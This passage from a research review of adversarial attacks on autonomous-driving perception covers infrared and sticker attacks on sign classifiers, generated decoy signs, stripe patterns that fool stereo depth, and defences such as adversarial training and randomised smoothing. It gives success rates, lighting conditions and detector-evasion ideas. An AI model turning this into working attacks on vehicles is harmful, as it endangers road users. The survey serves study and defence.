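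| Stop sign read as a chosen speed limit | 76.4%, 376 queries | 98.5%, 91 queries |
| Any wrong label | 95.1%, 68 queries | 98.0%, 72 queries |

Daylight weakens the attack because it makes the added light harder to see. For the first row on GTSRB, success fell from 96 per cent in near-darkness to 41 per cent at 4,000 lux, a measure of the light falling on the sign, and to 5 per cent at 5,000 lux. Hiding a sign from a detector was easier, and with YOLOv8 it still worked on 85 per cent of pictures at 5,000 lux. But Ma and colleagues, who tested a different attack outdoors, measured about 7,000 lux on a cloudy day and 18,000 on a sunny one. The infrared attack is therefore mainly a danger at dusk, at night or in deep shade.

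For real signs, Zimmer and colleagues prepared ten patterns per goal, using expectation over transformation (EoT) and up to 2,500 queries for each pattern. At about 1,000 lux, all ten worked indoors for every goal, and eight to ten worked outdoors. In videos from a car at 30 km/h, the attack changed the label in 84 to 98 per cent of frames, depending on the goal, and hid the sign in 86 per cent. The hiding attack would fail against a car that stores a sign after one detection, because the car would detect the sign in the remaining 14 per cent of frames.

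Zimmer and colleagues argue that the attacker needs no access to the victim's classifier, because the patterns transfer. In simulation, a pattern made for one type of sign classifier fooled that type on 95 to 98 per cent of pictures and another type on 56 to 77 per cent. The patterns that hid signs transferred better, at about 93 per cent between two detectors. These were all untargeted or hiding attacks, so they provide little evidence on whether an attack that makes a classifier read a chosen speed limit would transfer.

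### How a black-box attack beat one with gradients

In one comparison, the near-infrared attack changed the label on 95.1 per cent of GTSRB images with an average of 68 queries. Two earlier infrared methods reached 82.6 and 74.6 per cent with 200 queries each. The weaker of the two used the model's gradients, but it scored about 20 points below the near-infrared attack, which required less access.

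The best white-box attack can't be worse than the best black-box one, but these two methods search different sets of patterns. The white-box method adjusts the shape and position of infrared patches under tighter constraints, while Zimmer and colleagues' method can switch up to 192 blocks anywhere on the sign.

Suppose that a sign has 256 blocks and that covering a block moves the gap between "stop" and "yield" by 0.04, in the attacker's favour for half of the blocks and against it for the others. An attacker who can choose any 128 blocks and gets three quarters of them right moves the gap by (96 − 32) × 0.04, or 2.56, just enough to close a gap of 2.5. An attacker who must cover one connected region of 128 blocks gets a mixture of both kinds, which typically moves the gap by about √128 × 0.04, or 0.45. Gradients help this attacker find the best region, but even a region that moves the gap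 three times as far falls far short of 2.5. In real networks, neighbouring blocks tend to have similar effects, so the difference between the two attackers is smaller.

When Zimmer and colleagues placed the blocks at random, with a single query and no search, the classifier still misread 45 per cent of the pictures, which suggests that fooling it was easy in this experiment.

The figures for the rival methods are also less certain than they look. Zimmer and colleagues adapted both methods, which were designed for other infrared attacks, to the sign classifier, and compared them with the new attack only in simulation, in near-darkness and for untargeted attacks. Both rivals used exactly 200 queries, which looks like a fixed limit, while the new attack stopped as soon as it succeeded and seems to have been allowed 1,000. If every failure used all 1,000 queries, failures account for about 49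 of the new attack's average of 68 queries, and a successful attack took only about 20. In that case, the new attack probably saves more than the reported 65 per cent of queries on most pictures, but its higher success rate may come partly from its higher limit.

### Counting the shapes on a sign

Standard defences did little against the infrared patterns. The attack still succeeded 62 to 68 per cent of the time against each of two smoothing filters and adversarial training. Zimmer and colleagues therefore propose detecting the attack by counting shapes, because a real sign contains few separate shapes and the infrared pattern adds many edges. Their detector runs Segment Anything, a general model that divides a picture into objects, and raises an alarm if the count exceeds a threshold.

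The detector's F1 score, which combines the share of attacks it catches with the share of its alarms that are correct, was 99 per cent on images from a stationary camera, and about 2 per cent of the attacks got through. On images from a moving car, the F1 score was 85 per cent and a quarter of the attacks got through, probably because distant signs are too small to divide reliably.

The best threshold was 22 shapes for the still camera and 9 for the moving one. A sign looks larger as a car approaches it, so the detector would need a threshold that changes with distance. The researchers also chose the thresholds using the same pictures on which they measured the detector, which tends to make a detector look more accurate than it is. An attacker who knew that the detector counts shapes could search for patterns with fewer of them.

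### Patterns that look ordinary

Some researchers disguise the attack as something common so that people don't notice it. Chi and colleagues mention patterns that resemble stains, and others have imitated shadows, snow and weathered paint on signs. Zimmer and colleagues consider such patterns easy to spot because they look unnatural, though this is their judgement and not a measurement.

Image generators offer another way. Ma and colleagues propose DiffSign, an appearing attack that makes a detector report a sign where people see a logo or graffiti. The attacker has a text-to-image model draw a picture and adjusts the model's starting noise and text input by gradients, to minimise

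L = L_s + λ · L_d.

L_d is the amount by which the detector's confidence in the false sign falls below its threshold, squared and then averaged over the best-placed boxes. With a threshold of 0.5, a box at 0.05 counts as 0.20 in the average, a box at 0.45 counts as 0.0025, and a box above 0.5 counts as zero. L_s measures how poorly the picture matches a description of the disguise, using CLIP, a model that compares pictures with text. The description leaves out the real sign's features, because otherwise the generator tends to write "STOP" on the picture.

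The gradients come from a surrogate detector, YOLOv5, so for any other detector this is a transfer attack. In 1,000 simulated scenes with a false stop sign, Ma and colleagues compared it with earlier attacks on eight detectors:

| Attack | On its own surrogate | Average over eight detectors |
|---|---|---|
| SIB, which changes single pixels | 98.6% | 17.0% |
| NDD, generated, without the word "STOP" | 8.3% | 15.3% |
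| NDD, generated, with the word "STOP" | 39.9% | 45.8% |
| DiffSign | 82.2% | 82.7% |

SIB fooled its own surrogate almost every time but the other seven detectors in only 0.5 to 20 per cent of scenes, so it had clearly overfitted. DiffSign did as well on other detectors as on its surrogate. A generator produces large shapes and colour areas, which different detectors probably process in similar ways, while the fine noise of a pixel attack depends more on one network. In a survey, 68 per cent of people took the NDD pictures for real signs, so the pictures were hardly covert.

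In outdoor video tests, DiffSign succeeded in 83.3 per cent of frames. The false speed limit sign worked in over 96 per cent of frames in sun, under cloud and at night, but the false stop sign's success rate fell from 85 per cent in sun to 48 per cent at night. The simulation poorly predicted how individual detectors would respond on video. For example, the false stop sign fooled DETR in 42 per cent of simulated scenes but 99 per cent of video frames.

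The four levels of access compare as follows:

| Access | Study | What the attacker chooses | Queries to the target per pattern | Result on real objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White-box | RP2 | Colours inside hand-drawn sticker shapes | None; uses gradients | Stop sign labelled as a speed limit of 45 |
| Score-based | Zimmer and colleagues | Which blocks of the sign the light reaches | Up to 2,500 | Wrong label in 84–98% of frames at 30 km/h |
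| Label-only | Feng and colleagues | Shape and colours of stickers | About 130,000 | Chosen label in 95.7%, 94.3% and 37.1% of photographs for three targets |
| Transfer | Ma and colleagues | A generated picture | None | False stop sign in 64–100% of frames on six other detectors |

It is hard to tell from these results which level of access is strongest, because each study set its own goal and used its own models, light and distances. The query counts show more clearly that physical attacks need far more queries than digital attacks with the same access. In the infrared study, the physical attack needed about 37 times as many if each pattern used its full 2,500 queries.

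### Whether others can repeat the results

Most of these figures come from the people who designed the attacks. Hamon and Junklewitz, of the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, tried to reproduce the white-box version of GRAPHITE from the paper and its published code. They had to fix faults in the code and look up settings that the paper didn't give, and eventually wrote their own version.

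Under the original simulated views, which were used for the optimisation, their patterns had a transform-robustness of 75.4 per cent, close to the published 77.5. This fell to 55.0 per cent under a different set of views, and to 68.4 per cent on the unchanged sign, which should be the easiest case. The patterns had apparently overfitted to one simulation, much as a transfer attack overfits its surrogate.

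In further tests, robustness fell from 70 per cent with no change to 35 per cent when the picture was brightened and 23 per cent when the perspective was changed, with each effect applied alone. With every effect combined, it was between 7 and 18 per cent. These changes may be harsher than what a camera sees on most roads, so the lowest figures aren't a forecast for real driving.

Hamon and Junklewitz then put printed patterns on a real European stop sign in a laboratory. Small changes in angle or distance made the attack fail, while changes in the artificial lighting mattered less. They concluded that a team with expertise in AI and security but limited time could not build a reliable process for making such stickers, and that attacks on real roads would take a lot of money and knowledge.

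Their study covers only the white-box version of one attack, so it doesn't contradict the field results for the label-only version. It also doesn't cover the infrared attack, whose code is public. It does lower the estimated threat from attackers who would just download a tool and print the result.

Hamon and Junklewitz add that random changes to a sign might achieve something similar with less effort. The infrared experiment gives some support for this in untargeted attacks, since randomly placed blocks caused an error on 45 per cent of pictures. To make a model mistake a stop sign for a particular speed limit, an attacker would still need to optimise the pattern.

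## Which robustness results for image classifiers hold for driving perception

Most research on evasion attacks uses image classifiers, but a car's vision system also contains models with other kinds of output. A detector locates and classifies objects. A segmentation model gives every pixel a class, such as road, pavement or traffic sign. Depth models output distances, and lane models output curves. Some findings about classifiers hold for these models, and others only in part.

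### Undefended detectors

RobustBench, the public ranking of defended classifiers, includes one ordinary CIFAR-10 network for comparison. It classifies 94.78 per cent of clean pictures correctly, but none when an attacker can change each pixel value by up to 8/255.

Detectors need a different measure from classifiers because they can miss objects, report false ones or draw a box in the wrong place. A box counts as correct if it has the right class and overlaps enough with the true box. The overlap, called intersection over union (IoU), is the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. If two boxes are each 40 × 40 pixels and one is shifted 10 pixels sideways from the other, they share 1,200 pixels and cover 2,000, so their IoU is 0.6.

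Average precision (AP) combines these judgements for one class. The researcher sorts the detector's boxes from most to least confident, goes down the list, and notes at each correct box what share of the boxes so far are correct. AP is the average of these shares over all the real objects, with a missed object counting as zero. Mean average precision (mAP) is the average of AP over all classes, and often over several IoU thresholds too.

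Suppose a test contains two stop signs, and the detector finds them with confidences of 0.90 and 0.80. The AP is then 1.

| Attack | Boxes in order of confidence | AP |
|---|---|---|
| None | Real, real | 1.00 |
| Hides the second sign | Real | 0.50 |
| Adds a false sign at 0.85 | Real, false, real | 0.83 |
| Adds a false sign at 0.70 | Real, real, false | 1.00 |

The last attack doesn't change the AP, but a car with a threshold of 0.5 would still react to the false sign. An appearing attack can therefore be dangerous even when mAP falls only slightly.

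Nguyen and colleagues ran five open-source attack methods against two undefended detectors, using 5,000 everyday photographs from the COCO dataset. With a perturbation budget of 10/255 and ten gradient steps, the strongest attack lowered the mAP of Faster R-CNN from 58.1 to 25.8 and that of YOLOv3 from 52.8 to 21.7. Small perturbations therefore badly damage detectors as well as classifiers, although both detectors kept more than 40 per cent of their original mAP.

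The remaining score probably has more to do with the attack than with the detectors. Nguyen and colleagues used a version of TOG that they had rewritten for a different software framework. In Chow and colleagues' original test, a hiding attack with ten steps and a smaller budget cut YOLOv3's mAP almost to zero, while the rewritten hiding attack left it at 32.1. The two tests also used different photographs and trained weights, so they aren't exactly comparable. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that their results may differ from those in the original papers.

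### Which attack is strongest

The same experiments show whether the attacks rank in the same order when the conditions change. The table gives the mAP after each attack, so a lower number means a stronger attack.

| Attack | Faster R-CNN, 1 step | Faster R-CNN, 10 steps | YOLOv3, 1 step | YOLOv3, 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TOG, raising the detector's training loss | 48.3 | 25.8 | 45.0 | 21.7 |
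| TOG, hiding objects | 44.8 | 40.2 | 39.9 | 32.1 |
| EBAD, using the detector's own gradients | 44.0 | 45.1 | 39.2 | 41.2 |
| CAT, using both detectors' gradients | 54.4 | 48.4 | 48.1 | 44.3 |
| DPatch, changing one small patch | 55.3 | 54.4 | 51.4 | 50.7 |

The five attacks rank in the same order on both detectors, but the ranking changes with the number of steps. EBAD is the strongest after one step and third after ten, while the first version of TOG moves from third to first.

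On classifiers, more steps of PGD normally make the attack stronger. EBAD adapts PGD to detectors, but it was slightly less effective after ten steps than after one. Nguyen and colleagues found that its average change per pixel value started near the limit of 10 brightness levels and then shrank to about 5. They suggest that an objective designed to reduce a classifier's accuracy doesn't directly reduce mAP.

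DPatch ranks last partly because the attacks were limited to ten steps. The original DPatch experiments used at least 1,000, so a ten-step result gives little evidence of how dangerous a finished patch would be. An attacker who prepares a sticker in advance has time for many thousands of steps, so a ten-step ranking is a poor guide to attacks on signs.

Nguyen and colleagues also computed EBAD attacks on each of seven detectors and tried them on all seven, using 500 photographs. They found no correlation between a detector's robustness to white-box attacks and its robustness to attacks computed on other models. A small YOLOv3 lost the largest share of its mAP of any detector (43.4 per cent) to an attack that used its own gradients, but the smallest share (4.4 per cent on average) to attacks computed on the others. A manufacturer therefore can't use a transfer test to predict how a detector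 would perform against an attacker who has extracted its weights.

Some of the apparent robustness in this test is doubtful. The transformer-based detector DETR lost only 8.0 per cent of its mAP to the white-box attack, the smallest loss of the seven, but it lost 8.8 per cent to an attack computed on another detector, RetinaNet. The white-box attack was therefore weaker than it could have been. It also did little more than random noise, which lowered DETR's mAP by 5.5 per cent on the full set of photographs with a budget of 10 brightness steps.

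In a larger transfer test, newer detectors lost less accuracy than older ones. An attack prepared on Faster R-CNN and YOLOv3 lowered the mAP of a Faster R-CNN with a different backbone (the network that extracts features from the picture) by 15.1 per cent. The loss was 4.1 per cent for the larger version of Grounding DINO, a newer detector that also learned from text, compared with 2.5 per cent for random noise. Preparing the attack on four surrogate models instead of two raised the losses to 23.3 and 6.1 per cent. These surrogates were all older designs, but pairing YOLOv3 with GLIP, a newer detector trained on pictures and text, was not much more effective against the newest detectors.

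Scores fell most on small objects. The attack prepared on two surrogates lowered the score of the Faster R-CNN with the different backbone by 27.2 per cent on objects smaller than 32 × 32 pixels and by 13.5 per cent on those larger than 96 × 96. For Grounding DINO, the losses were 11.9 and 1.5 per cent. With the camera in the earlier example, a sign stays in the smallest group until the car is about 60 metres away, a distance the car covers in less than five seconds at 30 miles per hour.

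Zheng and colleagues found that transfer attacks on image classifiers worked less well on smaller pictures. A small sign in a street scene is different because the attacker can also change the pixels around it, and the detector is often already less confident about small objects. Nguyen and colleagues knew of no research specifically on attacking or defending small objects.

### The standard sign classifiers are easy targets

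The 2017 stop-sign attack targeted a small classifier called LISA-CNN, named after its dataset of American signs. For German signs, researchers usually use a larger network, GTSRB-CNN. Many later papers tested their attacks only on these two networks, often with one dataset each, so it was unclear whether a high success rate came from the attack, the network or the pictures.

To separate the three, Pavlitska, Müller and Zöllner trained eight networks on both datasets (*Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on Traffic Sign Classifiers beyond Standard Baselines*, 2024). LISA-CNN, GTSRB-CNN and CNN-STN were designed for signs, and CNN-STN has a component that can straighten the picture before the network classifies it. The other five were general-purpose networks such as ResNet-18 and MobileNetV2. On clean pictures, all eight classified more than 99 per cent of American signs and 96 to 99.4 per cent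 of German signs correctly.

The attack worked much like RP2, except that it used only simulated views. One version used a penalty that favoured black, white and grey, so that the pattern might pass for dirt or graffiti, while the other could use any colour.

The grey version of the attack made GTSRB-CNN classify an American stop sign as a speed limit of 45 with 80 per cent confidence, and CNN-STN with 89 per cent. ResNet-18, DenseNet and EfficientNet made the same error, but with only 31 to 47 per cent confidence. MobileNetV2 and ShuffleNetV2 resisted both versions. Pavlitska and colleagues concluded that the standard traffic-sign networks are much easier to attack than general-purpose ones.

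Size alone doesn't explain the difference. GTSRB-CNN has about 16.5 million weights, more than any of the other seven networks, while MobileNetV2 has 3.5 million and resisted the attack. The evidence is thin, because the digital tests used only one stop sign and one speed limit sign per dataset. Pavlitska and colleagues left out larger networks such as ResNet-50, so their results don't show whether a large production model would resist.

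The researchers then printed the altered stop signs, pinned them to a white wall and moved a camera towards them. The table gives the attack success rate for each network and training set.

| Network | Trained on | Grey pattern | Visible pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| LISA-CNN | American signs | 100% | 100% |
| LISA-CNN | German signs | 1.7% | 39.1% |
| GTSRB-CNN | American signs | 52.0% | 61.0% |
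| GTSRB-CNN | German signs | 2.7% | 4.6% |
| CNN-STN | American signs | 0% | 0% |
| CNN-STN | German signs | 0% | 100% |

Under the grey pattern, LISA-CNN failed every time after training on American signs (LISA) but hardly ever after training on German ones (GTSRB), so the dataset matters at least as much as the network. Pavlitska and colleagues think the reason is LISA's smaller size, since their version has only 6,834 pictures in 16 classes, far fewer than GTSRB. Zimmer and colleagues' infrared attack also succeeded more often on American signs than on German ones.

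An attack that works in a digital test can fail on a printed sign. When tested digitally with one nearly invisible pattern, the American version of CNN-STN gave the false speed limit a confidence of over 99 per cent, but the printed sign never fooled it. The printer and camera probably removed most of the faint pattern.

LISA-CNN with American signs, the combination used in the famous early attack, was thus the easiest to fool. Other attacks tested only on that combination may do much worse on other networks and signs. Pavlitska and colleagues didn't test the general-purpose networks on printed signs, so the size of the difference on a real road is unknown.

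### Adversarial training

Adversarial training is the most widely studied defence for classifiers. Mądry and colleagues wrote it as two problems, one inside the other:

min over θ of E_(x,y) [ max over |δ_k| ≤ ε of L( f_θ(x + δ), y ) ].

In the inner problem, the attacker looks for the change δ within the budget that most raises the loss L on each training picture x with the correct label y. In the outer problem, the engineer adjusts the weights θ to minimize the average loss on these attacked pictures. In practice, the training program runs a few steps of PGD on each batch, then updates the weights once using the attacked pictures.

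Suppose one pixel value is on average 10 brightness steps higher in stop signs than in yield signs. The midpoint between the averages is 5 steps from each, so an attacker who can change the value by up to 8 steps can push an average value past the midpoint and make it count for the wrong sign. Against this attacker, a classifier does better to ignore the pixel. If the averages differ by 40 steps, an average value is still 12 steps on the correct side of the midpoint after the attack, so the pixel remains useful.

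This helps explain why adversarial training can lower accuracy on clean images, where the weak but real evidence in the ignored pixels would have helped.

The best published results are these:

| Test | Model | Accuracy on clean pictures | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Ordinary training | 94.78% | 0.00% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Mądry and colleagues (2018 version) | 87.14% | 44.04% |
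| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Best, WideResNet-94-16 | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | Best under AutoAttack | 75.13% | 44.78% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | Best under AutoAttack | 78.80% | 62.12% |

The CIFAR-10 figures come from RobustBench, and the last two come from *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026), which compared 186 robust classifiers from the RobustBench ranking with ordinary ones. The newest model in that ranking dates from 2024, but *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still lists the same WideResNet first on CIFAR-10.

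The ImageNet figure may be slightly too high. The model uses MeanSparse, which adds an operator to a trained network to block small variations in its features. On CIFAR-10, another MeanSparse model had an accuracy of 75.28 per cent under AutoAttack, which would have put it first. When researchers approximated the operator's gradient, as attackers do with rounding, its accuracy fell to 73.10 per cent. A second MeanSparse model fell from 72.08 to 68.94 per cent.

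### What robust training costs

The best robust CIFAR-10 model is only about one percentage point less accurate on clean images than RobustBench's undefended model, but it is a much larger network and was trained with 300 million extra synthetic images. Bunzel compared robust models with ordinary ones of the same or a similar design and found average losses in clean accuracy of 7.6 points on CIFAR-10, 17.5 on CIFAR-100 and 8.5 on ImageNet. For about half of the models, no accuracy was published for an ordinary model of the same design, so he used a related design. When he kept only exact matches, the loss on CIFAR-100 fell to 14.0 points and the other two hardly changed.

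The accuracy losses are larger on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, than on CIFAR-10, which has 10. A sign classifier with 43 classes falls between the two, but signs are simpler than photographs of animals and vehicles, so neither figure reliably predicts its loss. If a classifier that misreads 1 per cent of clean sign pictures lost 7.6 points of accuracy, it would misread about one in twelve.

Adversarial training also takes much more computing than ordinary training. Attacking each picture with seven steps of PGD and then updating the weights takes eight gradient computations instead of one. According to *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024), this has made it hard to scale up, although the best results have come from larger models and tens of millions of additional pictures.

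Adversarial training can also make a classifier less accurate in fog, which matters more on the road than in a benchmark. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues) reports results for four CIFAR-10 models on 1,000 pictures with heavy simulated fog. The ordinary model got 74.4 per cent right, while three adversarially trained ones got 38.8, 31.1 and 22.0 per cent. Adversarial training does improve average accuracy across all the types of corruption in the test, which also include noise and blur. But a manufacturer that chose a model by its robust accuracy alone might end up with a car that reads signs worse in fog.

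### Changes outside the training budget

A model trained against small changes to every pixel has no particular protection from a sticker, which can change a few pixels by any amount. *Auto-ART* (2026) cites a benchmark that tested 16 defended models against nine kinds of attack, at 20 strengths each. The models did worse than random guessing when scored by the worst result over all the attacks.

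Adversarial training also did little against Zimmer and colleagues' infrared patterns on signs. An engineer can train against patches too, but has to choose their sizes and positions, and an attacker can choose others.

RobustBench also leaves out many defences that a car could use. Croce and colleagues accept only models that have usable gradients, give the same output each time for the same picture, and don't solve an optimisation problem while classifying it. These rules keep the comparison reliable, because defences that break them often only make gradients harder to use. But they also exclude filters that add random noise before classification, so the ranking can't show whether such a filter would be worth adding to a car.

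### Training a detector to resist attacks

The inner problem has more parts for detectors than for classifiers, because a detector's loss adds the errors in class, objectness and box position. A change to the picture that raises one of these errors may lower another. Haichao Zhang and Jianyu Wang therefore proposed generating the attacked pictures from several parts of the loss.

Rare objects create another difficulty. If a street scene contains 20 cars and one stop sign, and each object contributes equally to the loss, the sign accounts for less than 5 per cent of it. The inner attack will then mostly disturb the cars, and the detector will hardly learn to resist attacks on signs. Pin-Chun Chen and colleagues adjust the loss to balance the classes' influence. For example, averaging the loss within each class first would make the cars and the sign each account for half.

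Nguyen and colleagues note that research on defending detectors is more limited than research on defending classifiers. They tested undefended detectors with ordinary training, which kept 21.7 and 25.8 points of mAP under one fairly weak attack with a budget of 10/255. These scores aren't comparable to the 73.71 per cent on CIFAR-10, which a defended model scored under a much stronger test. The units also differ, because mAP accounts for missed and false objects in scenes that may contain dozens of objects, while accuracy counts one label per picture.

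An engineer might try to save work by using an adversarially trained classifier as the detector's backbone. An attacker can still use the gradients of all the layers after the backbone, which propose regions, adjust boxes and assign classes. Fine-tuning the whole detector on ordinary images can also change the backbone's weights enough to remove its robustness. Freezing those weights would preserve the robustness but might make the detector less accurate.

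Nguyen and colleagues' results give some indirect evidence that the backbone alone doesn't determine a detector's robustness. Four of their seven detectors used an ordinary ResNet-50 backbone, and they lost 8.0, 17.4, 18.3 and 27.4 per cent of their mAP to the white-box EBAD attack. The detectors also had different weights and EBAD was weak against DETR, so part of this spread may come from the attack. An adversarially trained backbone could still help, particularly if the engineer also trains the rest of the detector on attacked images.

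### Segmentation, depth and lanes

The usual measure of segmentation accuracy is mean intersection over union (mIoU). A class's IoU is the number of pixels the model correctly labels as that class, divided by the number that belong to the class or receive its label. The mIoU is the average IoU over all classes, and robust mIoU is the mIoU on attacked images.

A sign of 30 × 30 pixels covers 900 of the 2.1 million pixels in a 2048 × 1024 picture. If an attack relabelled every sign pixel as "building", the share of correct pixels would fall by only 0.04 percentage points. If the dataset had 19 classes and the model's IoU for signs was 0.76, losing all the signs would lower the mIoU by four percentage points. The mIoU is therefore much more sensitive to this failure than pixel accuracy, but the IoU for signs alone is still the most useful figure for someone worried about signs.

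The dense adversary generation attack of 2017 worked on segmentation models as well as detectors, so the weakness isn't limited to models that output one label. But robustness is harder to measure for segmentation, because one perturbation has to change thousands of labels at once. With cross-entropy loss, the derivative with respect to the correct class's logit has magnitude 0.10 at a pixel where that class has probability 0.90, and 0.99 at a misclassified pixel where it has probability 0.01. The pixels the attack has already changed therefore dominate the gradient, and a simple PGD test can overestimate a segmentation model's robustness.

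Depth and lane models don't output labels, so an attack can shift their output gradually, and the researcher has to decide how large an error counts as a failure. A car 1.8 metres wide in the middle of a lane 3.6 metres wide has 0.9 metres to spare on each side, so it can tolerate an error of 0.2 metres in the lane's position but not one of 1 metre. Label-only attacks don't apply directly because they search for a boundary between labels, although the attacker could create such a boundary by checking whether the car leaves its lane.

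RobustBench ranks only image classifiers. A manufacturer can use its results to learn how to train a backbone, but they don't measure the robust accuracy of models that find lanes, estimate depth or label the road.

### What a guarantee covers

A certified defence comes with a proof that no attack of a stated kind can change the output, which a test with AutoAttack can't provide. One example listed on RobustBench is a small five-layer network for CIFAR-10. It classifies 44.73 per cent of clean pictures correctly and 32.64 per cent under AutoAttack, with a proven minimum of 32.24 per cent at 8/255. The proven minimum is close to the AutoAttack result, but the network misclassifies more than half of clean pictures.

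Randomised smoothing, which Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter developed in 2019, works with much larger networks. The software makes many copies of the picture, adds different random noise to each, classifies all of them and returns the most common label. If the network gives the correct label to noisy copies with a probability of at least p, and p is over one half, the result can't change for any perturbation with an L2 size below

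R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p).

Here σ is the strength of the noise, and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability to the matching number of standard deviations on a bell curve. A small change to the picture shifts the noisy copies only slightly, so most of them still look like noisy copies of the original, and the most common label stays the same.

The software can't measure p exactly, so it estimates a minimum from a sample. If σ is 0.25, or 64 brightness steps, and the network labels all 100 noisy copies of a stop sign correctly, then p is at least 0.933 with 99.9 per cent confidence, and R is 0.25 × 1.50, or about 0.38. In the 32 × 32 picture used earlier, changing every value by 8/255 has an L2 size of 1.74, more than four times the guaranteed distance. With 100,000 copies, all labelled correctly, R would rise to 0.95, still less than 1.74.

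Stronger noise would extend the guarantee but make signs harder for the network to recognise. Smoothing is also slow, because processing 100 noisy copies of every frame at 30 frames a second takes 3,000 runs of the network each second.

A sticker is far outside this guarantee. One that covers 10 × 10 pixels and changes each of their 300 colour values by half the brightness range has an L2 size of 8.7. The guarantee also doesn't cover a car turning, rain on the lens or a shadow across the sign, unless the total change is small enough.

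Ping-yeh Chiang and colleagues adapted smoothing to detectors. Their method takes the median of each box coordinate over the noisy copies, because coordinates can't be decided by vote. An attack with an L2 size of ε can move the median only as far as the values at the percentiles Φ(−ε/σ) and Φ(ε/σ) of the noisy copies of the original image. If ε and σ are both 0.25, these are the 16th and 84th percentiles. If the sign's left edge is at pixel 100 at the 16th percentile and pixel 104 at the 84th, the attacker can't move the reported edge outside that range.

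Guarantees against patches take a different form for detectors than for classifiers. PatchGuard, the classifier defence that GRAPHITE got around with scattered changes, protects against one patch up to a stated size. Chong Xiang and Prateek Mittal paired a detector with a classifier that checks whether an object is present, and their system raises an alarm if the two disagree. This can protect a sign against a hiding attack, but the alarm doesn't show what the sign means, and an attacker might set it off on purpose.

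On a road, the size of the patch in pixels also changes with distance. In the earlier example, a sign is 10 pixels wide at 200 metres, so a sticker a quarter as wide as the sign is 32 pixels wide at about 16 metres. A guarantee for patches up to 32 pixels would not hold at closer range. Farther away, masking could remove the sign along with the sticker. If each feature of the network depends on 17 × 17 pixels, the whole sign fits inside that area at distances beyond about 120 metres, so every feature that covers the whole sign also covers the sticker and would be masked.

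### Stripes that mislead stereo cameras

Some failures of driving perception have no equivalent in a classifier. One is in depth estimation with stereo cameras, according to the University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026), a news release about research led by Sara Rampazzi. A stereo system takes two pictures from cameras a short distance apart and finds the same point in both. If the point appears d pixels further to the side in one picture than in the other, its distance is

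Z = f · B / d,

where B is the distance between the cameras and f is their focal length, measured in pixels.

If two cameras are 0.3 metres apart and their focal length f is 1,000 pixels, a car 30 metres ahead appears shifted by a distance d of 10 pixels between their pictures. If the back of that car has vertical stripes that repeat every 5 pixels, the stripes match equally well at shifts of 5, 10 and 15 pixels. These shifts correspond to distances of 60, 30 and 20 metres, and the software can easily choose the wrong one.

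Let p be the width of one repeat of the pattern on the car, here 0.15 metres. A match that is off by k repeats gives the distance

Z′ = Z · B / (B + k·p).

With k = 1, the estimate is always two thirds of the true distance, so 30 metres becomes 20 and 15 metres becomes 10. An attacker has to optimise a sticker over many distances to fool a sign classifier, but the same stripes can mislead a stereo system by the same proportion throughout the car's approach. The system can still find the correct match using the edges of the pattern and the rest of the scene.

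Rampazzi's team, working with two universities in Japan, found the weakness in several sensors, conventional algorithms and AI models. In one test they projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a vehicle. The perception system estimated that part of the vehicle was closer than it was, which was enough to trigger an automatic response such as braking. A small pattern in the right place can be enough, and a striped fence can cause the same error without an attacker.

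Results from classifiers wouldn't predict this failure, because conventional stereo-matching software has no trained weights to attack. The attacker needs to know how stereo vision works, but doesn't need gradients, a surrogate model or queries. A perturbation limit such as 8/255 isn't relevant, since the stripes are plainly visible. Training on more examples of such patterns wouldn't remove the ambiguity in matching the two images.

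The team therefore changed the matching itself. For conventional algorithms, they added software that recognises repeated patterns and keeps the system from choosing the wrong match. They also modified the AI models to respond differently to these patterns. The University of Florida release includes no success rates for the attack or the defences. The team will present the full study at a security conference in November 2026.

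### Which findings carry over

| Finding about classifiers | Does it carry over? | Evidence from driving perception |
|---|---|---|
| Small perturbations defeat undefended models | Yes, to detectors and segmentation models | YOLOv3 falls from 52.8 to 21.7 mAP at 10/255 |
| A weak attack makes a model look robust | Yes | DETR lost more to a pattern from RetinaNet than to one from its own gradients |
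| Attacks keep the same order of strength | In part | Same order on two detectors, but a different order after 1 and 10 steps |
| Smaller pictures are harder to attack by transfer | No, for small objects in a scene | Faster R-CNN lost 27.2% on small objects and 13.5% on large ones |
| Standard sign classifiers represent other networks | In part | LISA-CNN was the easiest to fool; general-purpose networks untested on printed signs |
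| Adversarial training raises robustness | In part | Methods exist for detectors, but no standard test like RobustBench |
| A robust backbone protects the whole model | Open | Detectors with the same type of ordinary backbone lost 8.0% to 27.4% |
| Certified guarantees hold for the stated attack | In part | They can limit box movement or flag a hidden object, but stickers exceed the L2 limits |
| Robust accuracy can be compared between models | No common test for depth and lane models | RobustBench ranks only classifiers |
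| Defences protect small, distant objects | Untested | Nguyen and colleagues knew of no research on this |

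## Tests on production cars and in driving simulation

A car may still stop at a stop sign that its detector misses in most frames of a video, so researchers have to test or simulate a whole car to learn whether an attack would matter on a road. An attack succeeds at the system level if it changes what the vehicle displays or does.

### Thirty combinations on four cars

In their 2024 study of production cars, Wang and colleagues borrowed or rented four cars from the 2023 and 2024 model years. They don't identify the cars and say only that all four are among the Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra, Mazda CX-30 and Hyundai Tucson. Car 1 recognised only stop signs, Cars 3 and 4 only speed limits, and Car 2 both, so there were five functions to attack.

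The researchers looked for hiding attacks that had already transferred between detectors on real signs, and found three. The first was RP2, the sticker attack by Eykholt and colleagues, which they used in its 2018 version for detectors. SIB comes from a 2019 study by Yue Zhao and colleagues. FTE, by Wei Jia and colleagues (2022), had already fooled one production car of an unnamed model. None of the three had public code, so the team rebuilt them with advice from the original researchers. The rebuilt RP2 and FTE came within three percentage points of the published success rates on the original models, but the rebuilt SIB had a success rate of 84.5 per cent, against the published 60.5 per cent.

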